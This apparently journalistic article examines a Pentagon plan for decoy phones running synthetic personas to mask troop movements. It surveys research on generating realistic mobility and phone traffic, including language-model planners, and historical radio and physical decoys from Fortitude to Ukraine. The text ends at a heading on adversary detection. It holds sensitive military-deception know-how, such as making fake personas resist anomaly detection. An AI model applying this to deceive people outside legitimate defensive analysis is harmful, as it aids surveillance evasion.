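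The US government also has a conflict of interest. Wyden and the other signatories point out that the Pentagon has bought location data, including data from Muslim prayer apps and dating apps, and so has helped fund the industry that now endangers its troops. A complete ban on such sales would deprive US intelligence agencies of a source they use. Even a ban that worked perfectly wouldn't affect a foreign operator's records, because the operator doesn't need to buy them.

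### Why silence can inform an adversary

If soldiers' phones are taken away, an observer may notice that they have gone, as in the earlier example of the 40-phone compound, and the solicitation lists "periods of inactivity" as a clue. Changing the phones' settings mostly avoids this problem.

Phone silence is stronger evidence of a mission when a unit rarely goes silent for other reasons. Suppose a unit has a mission on 5% of days, and locks its phones away on 90% of mission days but only 5% of other days. Over 1,000 days, it would go silent on 45 of the 50 mission days and about 47 of the 950 others. An observer who knows these habits and sees the phones go quiet can therefore raise the estimated chance of a mission that day from 5% to 49% (45 in 92). If the phones stay on, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

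The unit could confuse the observer by also locking the phones away on half of its ordinary days, chosen at random. Silence would then raise the observer's estimate of the chance of a mission only from 5% to about 9%. But soldiers would be without their phones on 52 days in 100, compared with 9 before. With a permanent ban, the observer would learn nothing about timing from the silence, but soldiers would be without their phones every day.

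Families can also notice when soldiers' phones go silent. US units have long cut off phone and internet access after a casualty so that officers can tell the relatives first. Relatives who know this may take silence as a sign that someone has died, and an adversary who followed their worried posts could learn that an attack had caused harm.

A mobile operator may also be able to tell whether phones were switched off or shut away. A phone that is switched off usually sends the network a sign-off message. A phone shut in a metal locker stops responding, and the network marks it as unreachable after a set interval. Forty sign-off messages within ten minutes would look like the result of an order. Gaps in a data broker's file are weaker evidence, because a phone appears there only when an app reports its location.

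Decoys are meant to fill the gap in phone activity without taking phones away on half of all ordinary days. If personas filled it convincingly on nine silent days out of ten, the observer would miss most of the missions. When the observer did see silence, the chance of a mission would still be 49%, as long as the decoys failed equally often on mission days and other days.

Whether a decoy helps also depends on location. A building with no phones can stand out in a city, but an observer expects no phones in an empty desert. The soldiers who carried fitness trackers in such places in 2017 would have been harder to find if they had transmitted nothing. A decoy there could reveal a unit that nobody had noticed, so the case for using decoys is strongest where the adversary already knows that soldiers are present and is watching for a change.

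## How could software give a decoy phone a believable routine?

Military Times mentions no required method for generating the personas' behaviour, so companies would have to choose their own. Published research on synthetic movement and phone traffic is the best guide to what they could propose. Most of it comes from researchers who want realistic data for planning transport or testing networks without exposing anyone's records. None of the studies below tested a decoy. Their standard of realism is also lower than a decoy would need, because a transport planner has no reason to check whether each synthetic commuter is a real person.

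### Three layers that have to agree

A persona would have three layers. The bottom layer is the radio signal and the identifiers it carries. The middle layer is the timing and volume of the traffic. The top layer is the daily routine, meaning the places the persona goes and the people it contacts. An observer who sees more than one layer can compare them, so imitating one layer well is of little use if it contradicts another.

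A phone exchanges signalling messages with the network when it registers, opens or closes a connection, or moves between towers. *Characterizing and Modeling Control-Plane Traffic for Mobile Core Network* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) analysed a week of signalling from 37,325 devices on an American 4G network. The devices produced almost 197 million of these events, or about 750 per device per day.

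The researchers could tell phones, tablets and connected cars apart by the first eight digits of the device number, which identify the manufacturer and model. The three kinds of device also behaved differently. Phones had an open connection 16% of the time, compared with 7% for cars. Handovers, in which a connected device switches towers, made up 3.8% of phones' events and 6.6% of cars'. A persona with a phone's device number but a car's pattern of activity would therefore be inconsistent.

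In the busiest hour, the average phone requested a connection 2.3 times as often as in the quietest hour, but it made 86 times as many handovers between towers. Phones keep fetching data while their owners sleep, but they stop moving. A persona would therefore look wrong if it went completely silent at night or kept changing towers.

A decoy built around ordinary phone modems would reproduce much of a real phone's low-level network behavior automatically, because a modem follows the network's rules whatever the software above it does. Deciding what the invented user does all day is harder.

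### Replaying a real person's routine

The simplest solution is to record the activity on a volunteer's phone for a few weeks and replay it on the decoy. The layers of data agree with each other because they come from one person's real life. They also include details that nobody would think to invent, such as bursts of messages and the occasional odd trip.

But a recording runs out, and repeating it creates a cycle that no person has. It is also tied to a place and a period. The Nagoya traces that Mishra and colleagues studied include a typhoon, so replaying them in another year would show everybody staying at home on a Saturday for no visible reason. Four points are usually enough to single out a trace, so an adversary with a copy of the original data could also recognise the volunteer.

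In *Synthesizing Plausible Privacy-Preserving Location Traces* (2016), Vincent Bindschaedler and Reza Shokri set out to hide a person's real location among fake ones. They argued that existing fakes were easy to detect because they did not match how real people move. Their method starts from real traces but uses the role each place plays in someone's life. Two people in different districts can both have a home, a workplace and a place they regularly go in the evening, so software can move a routine to other addresses while keeping its structure. They also required that a published fake could plausibly have come from several different people's data, which protects the person it was based on. *Artificial Impostors for Location Privacy Preservation* (2018) continued this work with a method meant to produce such traces on a larger scale.

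### One persona's day in a state model

A state model generates a routine instead of replaying a recorded one. It divides life into a few states, such as sleep, travel and work, and gives the probability of moving from each to the next. Researchers can estimate these probabilities from many people's data. *LDPTrace* (2023), for example, builds synthetic traces from records of how users move between neighbouring areas. To protect privacy, each phone scrambles its user's data before sending it.

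Suppose a persona is a contractor who works at the 40-phone compound and lives in the nearest town. The model updates the persona every hour. Each row of this table gives the chances for the next hour. The figures are invented.

| Now | Asleep | At home, awake | Travelling | At work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| At home, awake | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| Travelling | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
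| At work | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Over a long period, this persona averages 8.3 hours a day asleep, 8.3 at work, 5.2 awake at home and 2.1 travelling, which is typical of an ordinary commuter.

The individual days are unrealistic, however. If the persona is asleep at 6 a.m., the chance of a normal morning, in which it is awake at 7, on the road at 8 and at work at 9, is 12.5% × 20% × 50%, or 1.25%. That is one morning in 80. The model doesn't account for the time of day, so in the long run the persona is as likely to be at work at 3 a.m. as at noon (about 35%). It also doesn't record where a journey began, so half the trips that start at home end there. And because the chance of leaving work is the same every hour, 23% of shifts last two hours or less and 12% last more than 16.

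All three faults can be fixed. The probabilities can depend on the hour and the day of the week. Travelling to work and travelling home can be separate states. The length of a shift can be drawn from a list of realistic lengths instead of depending on an hourly chance of leaving work. This last change makes the model a semi-Markov model. If the persona has a 90% chance of being up at 7 on a weekday, a 90% chance of then leaving by 8, and always arrives by 9, it has a normal morning 81% of the time. On a typical day, it might draw a shift of 8 hours and 40 minutes, leave at 5:40 p.m., get home an hour later and go to bed at 11.

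Meng and colleagues used a semi-Markov model for signalling, with states such as "connected" and "idle" in place of work and sleep. They first tried the standard formulas for random arrivals, which failed because real phone activity is burstier and has more very long gaps than those formulas predict. For phones, the standard formulas got the mix of events wrong by up to 37 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the semi-Markov model.

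The two kinds of model would have to be joined so that the persona's state at each hour determines what its phone does. If the contractor's phone produced 750 events a day and 3.8% of them were handovers, it would need about 28 handovers a day, mostly on the two journeys. A box on a shelf in the compound can't produce those unless somebody carries it to town and back, and then every persona in the box would make the same commute. A stationary decoy is therefore better at imitating people who live on site, as the soldiers do.

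### Generators trained on real traces

A neural generator learns regularities from recorded data, so nobody has to choose the states. *High-Fidelity Cellular Network Control-Plane Traffic Generation without Domain Knowledge* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of neural generator on signalling from 380,000 devices. One was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fakes and a second is trained to detect them. The other was a transformer, the design behind chatbots, which predicts the next event from the ones before it.

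The GAN broke the network's rules in 22.1% of its synthetic phones. A phone would break them, for example, by closing a connection it had never opened. The transformer broke the rules in 0.2% of its phones. A state model built on the official rules avoids such errors by design, but engineers have to revise it when the standard changes. The semi-Markov approach also needed 20,216 separate models to cover different groups of devices at different hours.

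These generators don't account for where a phone's owner is or why. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) simulated location and data use together in *Multi-Scale Diffusion Transformer for Jointly Simulating User Mobility and Mobile Traffic Pattern*. They trained a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, on one week of records from just over 2,000 people in central Shanghai in 2016. For every half hour, the model generates the simulated phone's base station and data volume.

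They measured realism with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Generating places and traffic together gave a score of 0.123 for traffic volume, and leaving out the places worsened it to 0.168. This is good evidence that the middle and top layers depend on each other, and that a decoy's designers shouldn't generate them separately.

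The same study also found two weaknesses that matter for making personas. The model reproduced the daily cycle of data use less accurately than any of its competitors, with an error of 0.026 against 0.015 for the best. Liu and colleagues suspect that their method handles sudden bursts better than steady rhythms. That matters little for some kinds of network planning, but an adversary who studies patterns of life looks at that daily rhythm. The model was also poor at reproducing how popular different places are across the whole population, scoring 0.353 where an older model scored 0.005. It seems to choose certain locations too often, so a dozen of its personas might crowd around the same few towers.

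Pang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) find similar weaknesses across the field in their review, *Synthetic Human Mobility Data Generation*. A neural generator's traces can look natural over short stretches but follow impossible routes or make no sense as a series of activities.

### Language models that plan the day

A language model is trained on a large amount of text about how people live, so it can write a plausible daily plan for a nurse on night shifts without using a nurse's phone records. Other software then turns the plan into places and times.

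*Large Language Models as Urban Residents* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMob, an early system that used GPT-3.5 to generate daily routines from real data. The data came from 100 people in Tokyo who had shared their whereabouts through Twitter and Foursquare. For each person, the model wrote ten descriptions of their habits. It rated how well each one fitted that person's days and other people's, and kept the one that best told them apart. It then inferred a motive for the day, in one version from the previous week's activities, and wrote a schedule in ten-minute steps.

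LLMob was good at reproducing what people do and when, but less good at geography. Its divergence from real daily routines was 0.125 (lower is better), compared with 0.318 for the best of seven older methods. For the distance between successive stops, it scored 0.053, compared with 0.008 for the best older method. For exact places and times together, it scored 0.559 on a scale where 0.693 means no overlap at all. That score is partly due to the small sample, because 100 people leave few records at any one spot, which makes overlap unlikely even for a good method. But *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a later system, tested on Tokyo data, that was also better on timing and routine than on space.

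Language models also make it easy to change the simulated circumstances. Wang and colleagues told the model in a few sentences that there was a pandemic and that the government had asked people to postpone travel and work from home. The synthetic residents went out less, and their activity patterns came closer to real ones from 2021. To make the same change, a state model would need new probabilities, and a neural generator might need new training data.

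*TrajGenAgent* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more strictly. Its language model only writes the sequence of activities, such as home, work, restaurant, home, and later suggests how long each visit lasts. Fixed rules choose the places and calculate travel times from distance and the person's usual speed. The researchers also tried letting the language model decide when to call the tools that supply places and times. It completed every necessary step in only 9.8% of the synthetic days, compared with 100% when the sequence was fixed. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, dates from 2024, and current models are far better at such tasks. But since every day's schedule requires the same few steps, there is little reason to let the model choose their order.

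IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, supported this work. Li and colleagues say the work's main purpose is to study urban movement, and they do not mention decoys.

LLMob and TrajGenAgent imitate particular people and need those people's past movements to do so. This limitation matters more for decoys than for city planning, because an invented persona has no past movements. Pang and colleagues treat the need for such data as one of the main differences between methods, and they find that few methods can create new people, explain what those people are doing and match a real population at once. MobAgent, a system described in the survey, comes closer. It takes a profile with age, income, occupation, and home and work setting, and writes a travel diary using patterns found among similar people in a large survey from Shenzhen.

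None of these systems produces all three layers. Kong's transformer generates signalling without places, Liu's diffusion model works in half-hour steps, and the language models produce only a list of visits. The biggest gap is contacts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents don't interact, so no one in their simulated Tokyo meets a friend or joins a relative for dinner. A decoy's designers would have to invent a believable circle of people for each persona to call or message, and a person or machine would have to be on the other end.

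### Why the right averages can produce the wrong people

The first version of the contractor had the right averages, but its individual days were impossible. Correct averages can also hide a problem when every day looks plausible. If the same 20 of a town's 100 phones are at the gym every evening, a generator that uses only the average will give each of its 100 personas a 20% chance of going, which spreads the habit of 20 people across all 100. An observer who counts phones at the gym will see about 20 each evening in both cases. After ten evenings, however, 80 of the real people will never have been there, compared with only about 11 of the personas.

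Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the part of TrajGenAgent that calculates travel times. On one of their two datasets, six of seven average measures, including daily distance and number of places visited, stayed the same or improved slightly. Only the length of visits got clearly worse. They then ran the traces through a program that looks for abnormal behaviour in individuals. It gave a synthetic person a higher suspicion score than a real one in 72% of random pairs with the travel-time module in place, and in 99% without it. Guessing would give 50%.

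Both datasets in this test were synthetic, so the "real" people came from a simulator, and actual people are messier. An analyst who checked the length of visits would have noticed the change without any special program, but one who checked only distances and places would have thought the crippled version at least as good as the full one. A persona can therefore meet the Pentagon's standard for basic traffic analysis and still fail completely against behavioural tracking, the other level of performance.

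### Where the training data would come from

Operators hold the best records of phone signalling and rarely share them. Meng's and Kong's teams both included researchers from AT&T Labs, and outsiders would struggle to repeat their work. Other sources show less. Pang and colleagues note that travel surveys record why people travel but cover few people and are seldom updated, and that GPS traces track movement precisely but usually don't record its purpose. According to *NetSpatial* (2026), some newer traffic generators can't produce data for an area without existing measurements from it.

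A company building personas would first have to decide whom they should resemble. A persona that stands in for a soldier who has left on a mission should behave like the other soldiers at that base, with their guard shifts, shared mealtimes and calls home across several time zones. A model trained on commuters in Shanghai or Tokyo would get most of this wrong. The best data would come from the troops' own phones, and the Pentagon could collect it from volunteers without asking any foreign operator. But the dataset would record in detail the routines the Pentagon wants to hide, and an adversary who stole it would have both a baseline of the troops' normal behavior and the data used to train the decoys.

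Personas meant to pass for local residents or contractors need local habits, such as the right weekend, prayer times or a long midday break. Language models may not know such habits reliably. In *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) tested what several models knew about movement in four American metropolitan areas. They described the residents and buildings of neighbourhoods and asked the models whether various measures of movement there would be low, medium or high. They then checked the answers against commercial phone data for 2021. The best language model was right 43.5% of the time, while simpler models trained on local data reached 58%.

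Guessing among three equally common answers would be right a third of the time, so the language models did better than chance. But they tended to apply the same rules of thumb in every city, whether or not the data supported them. The test covered whole neighbourhoods and gave the models no examples, so it doesn't show how well they could write one person's day if given local data. But the cities were American, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about American cities. Earlier research cited by Abrar and colleagues found that models recall facts about low-income and non-Western countries much less reliably, and US troops are deployed in several of those countries.

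Local data also goes out of date. Liu's Shanghai records are ten years old, and people use their phones differently now. A unit arriving somewhere new may have to start with generic habits and adjust them over the first weeks, while the adversary is also learning what is normal there.

### What could run on the device

If the battery made up half of the device's 2-pound limit, it would hold roughly 110 watt-hours with current technology, enough to run the whole device, including its radios, at about 3 watts for 36 hours. TrajGenAgent ran on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that can draw 700 watts, which would drain that battery in less than ten minutes. Its language model has 32 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, as much as a high-end phone's total memory.

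The device doesn't need to do this work itself, though. Li and colleagues generated 34,000 days of visits in 1.67 hours on one such chip, or about a fifth of a second per day. At that rate, a year of visits for four personas would take just over four minutes. The real time would be somewhat longer, because much of the speed comes from processing many days at once, but a server could still prepare the schedules long before a deployment. The schedules would also be easy to store. Four personas with 750 events a day each would produce about 1.1 million events in a year, which would fit in some 20 megabytes.

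That may be one reason why the department wants mission-planning software along with the boxes. But a plan written in advance can't account for a power cut, a sudden curfew or a storm. On the day of the typhoon in Nagoya, a persona with a fixed schedule would have gone to work as usual. A small state model on the device could handle some of these disruptions, since looking up a probability in a table takes almost no power and the table could include a row for days when everyone stays at home. The device would still need a signal that such a day had come. This could be a message from headquarters or a drop in the radio traffic around it, though relying on traffic would risk mistaking an ordinary quiet evening for a curfew.

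## What have earlier decoys and false radio traffic achieved?

A decoy has worked if an adversary believed it and acted on that belief, and if someone can show that this happened. US doctrine similarly requires a deception to lead an enemy commander to a specific decision, according to Ryan and Singer's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025). NATO doctrine adds that friendly forces should be able to check whether the deception is working. The decoys most like the Pentagon's device have hardly been used against an adversary, so most of the evidence comes from older or cruder deceptions.

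### A campus in place of a battlefield

The closest published precedent is an experiment at the University of Colorado Boulder. In *Military Decoys for the Digital Age*, Tschimben, Bates and colleagues (2024) placed a Wi-Fi decoy at each of three campus locations to simulate the network activity of a military scenario. They hoped that realistic activity in other places would make the real operation harder to pick out. They used campus Wi-Fi data in place of mobile network data.

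The decoys followed a model of how many devices connect at a given place over the day. *Modeling and Generation of Realistic Network Activity*, a companion paper by Tschimben, Bates and colleagues, explains the method most fully. Its data came from the university's IT office, which removed everything except the number of users in each building. The records ran from July 2019 to the start of the pandemic in March 2020. New counts arrived every 3 to 12 minutes, with some gaps of hours or days, so the researchers estimated a value for every ten minutes, or 144 a day.

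They then used nonnegative matrix factorization, which looks for a few basic daily patterns that can be combined in varying amounts to approximate every day in the record. The method is written D ≈ WH, where D holds the counts, with one column per day. Each column of W is a basic pattern, and H gives the amount of each pattern on each day. The program starts with random numbers in W and H and keeps adjusting them to bring WH closer to D. In *Identifying Population Movements with Non-Negative Matrix Factorization from Wi-Fi User Counts* (2021), Huffman, Davis and colleagues had already applied the method to the campus library, where four patterns were enough to reproduce the general daily rhythm.

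Suppose two patterns are enough to describe how many devices are in a library in the morning, at noon and in the evening. The "lectures" pattern has 10, 40 and 10 devices, and the "evening study" pattern has 0, 10 and 30. A weekday with two parts lectures and one part evening study has 20, 90 and 50 devices. A Saturday with half a part lectures and one part evening study has 5, 30 and 35. To make that Saturday look like the weekday, decoys would have to add one and a half parts lectures, or 15, 60 and 15 devices.

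"Nonnegative" means that no pattern or amount can fall below zero. This suits decoys, which can add activity on a quiet Saturday but can't remove it on a busy Monday. One weakness of the method is that researchers have to choose the number of patterns in advance, and different choices give different patterns. The program may also settle on a solution that is not the best one.

The companion paper reports a calculation and a live test. In the calculation, the researchers added modelled activity to old recordings, without transmitting anything, and made the library's weekend look like weekdays. They ran the live test on a Thursday afternoon on the third floor of the aerospace building, which is so quiet that its minimum count of two devices comes from vending machines. A Raspberry Pi (a computer about the size of a bank card) with a USB Wi-Fi adapter generated hardware addresses that began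 with real manufacturers' prefixes and connected under each one as if it were a separate device. The university's records then showed much more activity than on a typical Thursday afternoon and night.

In that paper, combining the two so that one Pi would reproduce a modelled day was still future work. The 2024 experiment seems to have done this, since according to its abstract the models translated effectively into real network activity.

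The operator's counts included the false devices, so an observer who looked only at totals would have had the wrong numbers. But the live test had no adversary, so nobody tried to distinguish the invented devices from students' devices or made a decision because of them. According to the 2024 paper's abstract, the decoys help by "confusing adversarial detection", but the abstract doesn't describe any analyst they confused.

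The model also has no information about individuals, because its data contained only counts. It could help defeat basic traffic analysis but couldn't keep a persona's habits consistent for several weeks.

A mobile network would also be harder to enter. The campus network accepted made-up hardware addresses from the Pi, but a SIM must authenticate with a secret key that its home operator also holds, so one small computer can't create new subscribers on its own.

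### The project behind the experiment

The Boulder team's wider project, GHOST, has nearly the same aim as the Pentagon's request. GHOST is meant to let Americans use foreign 5G networks whose operators may be hostile. The Pentagon's research office helped pay for the early work, and the National Science Foundation then awarded the project $4.98 million for the three years to 31 August 2026. The decoy topic's pre-release began two days after that date, which may be a coincidence.

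GHOST was meant to add invented users to a network and false traffic that would suggest a real operation at a particular place. It would run as hidden software on ordinary phones. Keith Gremban, who led the project, said that even someone who captured a phone would have trouble noticing anything unusual (CU Boulder, 2023).

The project also planned to swap subscriber numbers, device numbers and patterns of use between users. Devices that stayed behind could then continue the phone activity of soldiers who had left, which invented personas can't do. Those soldiers would need different identities for the phones they took with them.

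By the National Science Foundation's description, the project succeeds if a network operator can't identify or track individuals, an analyst can't detect regular patterns or significant changes, and false traffic misleads the analyst. The team promised to test this on a real 5G network in several operational scenarios. Searches have found no published results from such a test. Those results would be the best available evidence on whether the Pentagon's idea can work.

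### Ninety-nine phones in a wagon

The clearest demonstration with actual phones came from an artist, Simon Weckert, who pulled a wagon of 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin, all with Google Maps open. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What electronic warfare can learn from a wagon full of smartphones*, the map first showed nothing, then a slowdown, and finally a deep red line, as if traffic were at a standstill. Tschimben and colleagues write in their companion paper that Google Maps diverted drivers away from the street.

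In this case the hoax fooled an algorithm, and anyone could see the result because Google publishes the map. However, the phones were real and moved at a plausible speed for a traffic jam, and Google had little reason to expect a hoax. A foreign intelligence service would have more reason to be suspicious and wouldn't publish its conclusions.

### Synthetic military radio traffic

Armies have also begun to use AI to imitate their own radio networks. In November 2018, the Australian company Penten announced a "wireless artificial intelligence decoy" for the Australian Army that would emit false radio signals to hide units' locations (Penten, 2018). Penten merged with the British firm Amiosec in April 2025 to form PentenAmio (Majumdar, *AUKUS partners test Australian EW systems in Maritime Big Play exercise*).

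The new company's product, TrapRadio, is a transmitter that covers 30 to 520 MHz at up to 10 watts, with a planning application on a tablet, according to Ebbutt's *PentenAmio reveals TrapRadio electronic deception system*. At an arms fair in September 2025, the application showed three radio networks on different frequencies. A company representative said that users can load the radio characteristics of a typical unit, and AI then creates a matching set of networks and reproduces the unit's pattern of life. Users can adjust the number and size of the false units, the types of radio and the pace of operations. These are the maker's claims, and they include no figure for how often the system has misled anyone.

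TrapRadio could not pass for ordinary phones, because most mobile networks use frequencies above 600 MHz. Its task is also simpler than a decoy phone's in one respect, because it can be noticed without joining someone else's network.

Australian soldiers tested TrapRadio in early 2025 at Fort Irwin, California, during a multinational exercise that included about 140 Australians. Captain Wayne Mulhall, who helped to run the test, said that it imitates high-value targets and so "creates a dilemma for adversary operators", according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). The department's article includes no measured results and no account of how the soldiers playing the enemy reacted. iTnews' *Defence trials AI radiocomms deception technology* repeats Mulhall's remarks and adds no results. The test may have created the intended dilemma, but neither article provides evidence that it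 did.

In January 2025, the Australian government signed 12-month contracts for further development with PentenAmio and a second company, worth more than A$8 million in total, according to the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator's *AUKUS Electronic Warfare Innovation Challenge*. PentenAmio demonstrated a technology called Next Generation Electronic Deception at a naval exercise that August and again at a later one. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting-edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) describes the later demonstration. Neither account says whether the technology is TrapRadio under another name or how well it performed.

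Two American soldiers, Captain Christopher Flournoy and Staff Sergeant Michael Holloway, developed a simpler device with colleagues. Armada International's *Beware of Imitations* (2023) traces the idea to November 2022, when a signals officer pointed out that an enemy could locate units from their radio emissions. Encryption doesn't prevent this. The soldiers decided to fill the area with false emissions so that an enemy couldn't tell which were real. In their Electromagnetic Warfare Decoy Emitter, an analogue synthesizer produces the signals, and a separate unit controls what it sends. The device can also work as a jammer.

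The team tested the emitter in September 2023 and won an Army innovation competition that autumn. Flournoy said the hardest parts were making the emissions look legitimate and getting approval to use an experimental transmitter. At that stage, the Army rated the design as validated only in laboratory conditions. *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (Knight, 2024) gives the same rating in very similar words, so it may be repeating the earlier article rather than reporting a lack of progress.

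Knight also mentions MAGPIE, which the Army tested in early 2024. It copies a real unit's signals and rebroadcasts them, and can imitate anything from a company to a division. This is the radio equivalent of replaying a volunteer's phone activity. Knight says MAGPIE is meant to confuse enemy listeners but doesn't report whether it did.

### Inflatable guns that drew fire

An exercise in Germany in early 2025 came closer to showing an effect on an opponent. The 3rd Brigade of the US Army's 10th Mountain Division placed inflatable artillery pieces some distance from its real guns, with radio emitters beside them producing a signal it knew the other side was looking for. According to TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025), the opposing force detected the signals, sent a drone or a scout to check, and fired at the decoys on three occasions. The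 brigade had radars ready to trace the shells, and it "destroyed" the opposing guns with simulated return fire.

In this case, the opposing force fairly clearly mistook the decoys for artillery, because it fired at them and gave away its own positions. The account comes from the brigade's commander, Colonel Josh Glonek, who did not say how many decoys his soldiers had set up or how often the opposing force ignored one. Without those numbers, we can't judge how well the decoys worked, since three successes would be much more impressive out of four attempts than out of forty.

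The signals attracted attention, but drawing fire also required an inflatable gun that could convince a drone or scout. A decoy phone in an empty barracks could attract the same kind of check, and a drone that looked through the window would see that no one was there. Drones also make such checks easy. Glonek's brigade had more than 150 of them in the exercise, and they observed 90% of its own artillery missions.

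A deception meant to provoke the enemy is also easier to confirm than one meant to hide something. The brigade wanted the enemy to shoot, and could count the shots. A phone decoy that hides a team's departure is supposed to produce no reaction. An adversary who does nothing may have believed the personas, seen through them and chosen to wait, or never looked at the data. The unit would need some insight into the adversary's thinking to know which.

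### Operation Fortitude

In 1944, the Allies wanted Germany to expect the main invasion of France near Calais instead of in Normandy. Their deception plan, Operation Fortitude, gave General George Patton a largely fictitious army group in south-east England. Signallers transmitted the radio traffic that its headquarters and divisions would have produced. Signallers in Scotland did the same for an invented army that appeared to threaten Norway. Fortitude was part of a larger plan, Bodyguard, which aimed to keep Hitler guessing about where the Allies would land (Posey and Zesinger, *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, 2025).

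The plan as a whole succeeded. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings of 6 June, waiting for a second invasion that never came. The Allies followed much of this at the time by reading encrypted German messages, and later learned the reasons from captured documents and interrogations.

The false radio traffic probably deserves only a small part of the credit. Roger Hesketh, a British officer who had worked on the deception and wrote its internal history after the war, compared the Allied plans with German records. He attributed the success overwhelmingly to double agents and found little sign that the radio networks had influenced German assessments. One agent, codenamed Garbo, told his German handlers on 9 June that Normandy was a diversion, and the German high command soon halted armoured reinforcements it had ordered there.

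The dummy equipment probably mattered even less, because by the spring of 1944 few German reconnaissance aircraft were getting through to photograph anything in England. *To Survive, Deceive* (Hémez, 2021) opens with a famous photograph of such equipment, in which four men carry what seems to be a 30-ton Sherman tank.

The radio traffic may still have been necessary. If Patton's army group had sent no messages, German listeners might have started to doubt the agents who said it existed. This is hard to check in the records, because an analyst who finds nothing suspicious has little reason to write that down. If this is right, phone personas might also help by keeping a story believable after the enemy has heard it from a source it trusts, but few small units have a double agent like Garbo to tell it.

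### The missing carriers before Pearl Harbor

Before attacking Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Japan seems to have hidden its fleet's movements by both cutting real radio traffic and adding false traffic. Six aircraft carriers left northern Japan on 26 November under orders to keep radio silence. By several accounts, shore stations and other ships meanwhile sent messages that seemed to come from the carriers. According to some accounts, the carriers' regular radio operators stayed behind to help, because experienced listeners could recognise an operator's touch on the Morse key.

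American codebreakers could not then read most Japanese naval messages, so the US Pacific Fleet depended heavily on traffic analysis. On 2 December, its intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, told Admiral Husband Kimmel that he did not know where four of the carriers were. Layton thought they were probably in home waters. Kimmel ordered no search of the ocean to the north, where the carriers were approaching. Both men later testified at official inquiries, so the record of what they believed is unusually good.

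Historians are less certain what caused that belief, because they disagree about how much false traffic Japan sent. Robert Hanyok, a former historian at the US National Security Agency, argued in 2008 that Japan had planned to combine radio silence with deceptive transmissions, and that together these persuaded American analysts that the carriers had stayed at home. Other historians give more weight to the silence and are more cautious about the stories of imitated operators. Japan destroyed many naval records in 1945, so historians rely on the later memories of Japanese officers and on American intercepts, in which a good fake is hard to tell from an ordinary message.

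Silence alone could have misled Layton. Earlier in 1941, the carriers had gone quiet while other Japanese forces moved, and American analysts had concluded that the carriers were waiting in home waters. They interpreted the new silence the same way. Whether or not Japan intended it, the earlier quiet spells made the new one look routine, just as locking a unit's phones away on ordinary days would make their silence during an operation look routine.

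### An ambush over North Vietnam

Cause and effect are clearer in Operation Bolo, in 1967. North Vietnam's new MiG-21 fighters had been attacking American F-105 bombers, which were less agile and flew predictable routes. Colonel Robin Olds sent F-4 fighters in their place. According to Posey and Zesinger, the F-4 crews imitated the bombers' radio chatter and procedures, and their aircraft carried the bombers' jamming pods so that they would have the same signature. The MiG pilots came up to attack what they thought were bombers. The Americans shot down seven MiGs and lost no aircraft, and the North Vietnamese air force stayed on the ground for four months.

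Olds's pilots had the advantage of imitating a routine. The adversary had seen the same signature on the same routes many times and had a settled response to it. Doctrine recommends this approach because reinforcing an existing belief is easier than creating a new one. Phone personas that imitate a compound's usual evening activity would have the same advantage, but personas meant to suggest a unit in a new place would not.

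Posey and Zesinger also cite a study by the historian Barton Whaley, who compared 124 battles between 1914 and 1969. The table shows how many casualties the defender suffered for each attacking casualty.

| | Attacker used no deception | Attacker used deception |
|---|---|---|
| No surprise | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Surprise | 2.0 | 6.3 |

Deception made little difference when it failed to produce surprise. When it did produce surprise, the ratio was about three times as good as with surprise without deception. Whaley later estimated that deception has at least an 80% chance of producing surprise.

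The figures are less conclusive than they look. A commander who plans a good deception may also plan a good attack, so the deception may not explain all of the advantage. Historians are also more likely to learn about a trick that worked than about one that failed because the enemy never noticed it. And none of the battles involved software that can monitor thousands of phones at once.

### Decoys in Ukraine

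Ukraine has used decoys in combat since 2022. In August of that year, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Cruise missiles are expensive, so firing one at a wooden launcher is strong evidence that the attacker thought it was real. But the count came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in making Russia look foolish.

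Posey and Zesinger write that Ukraine has since moved to decoys that imitate more than a vehicle's shape and also deceive other kinds of sensor. TWZ reproduces a February 2024 social media post whose author suspected that a Russian strike in the Kharkiv region had destroyed a high-quality copy of a German air-defence system and its radar. The post can't show whether the Russian commander took the copy for a real system.

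In December 2024, Ukrainian forces used recorded voices as decoys in an attack near the village of Lyptsi, also in the Kharkiv region. Ryan and Singer report that drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to make it seem that Ukrainian soldiers were there. Dozens of armed ground robots then attacked from an unexpected direction with drones overhead, and they took a section of trench without any person crossing the line. The voices may have contributed little to this success, because the defenders had never faced an assault by robots before and that alone could have surprised them.

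Newer Ukrainian equipment covers a much wider range of signals. Udinmwen (2026), in *Mockingbird system uses fake RF emissions to bait enemy sensors*, describes a system that a Ukrainian veteran had just unveiled. It reportedly imitates radars, armoured columns and drones at distances of up to 100 kilometres, on frequencies from 30 MHz to 40 GHz. That range includes mobile phone bands, but transmitting on them would not give the system working subscriptions. These figures describe what Mockingbird can transmit and don't show how Russian forces have responded to it.

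Any success in Ukraine may also be brief. Glonek, whose brigade studied the war before its exercise in Germany, said that the two sides now counter each other's electronic measures weekly or even daily. A decoy phone issued with fixed software could face an adversary who had already learned to recognise it.

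## Could an adversary's AI tell a decoy from a person?

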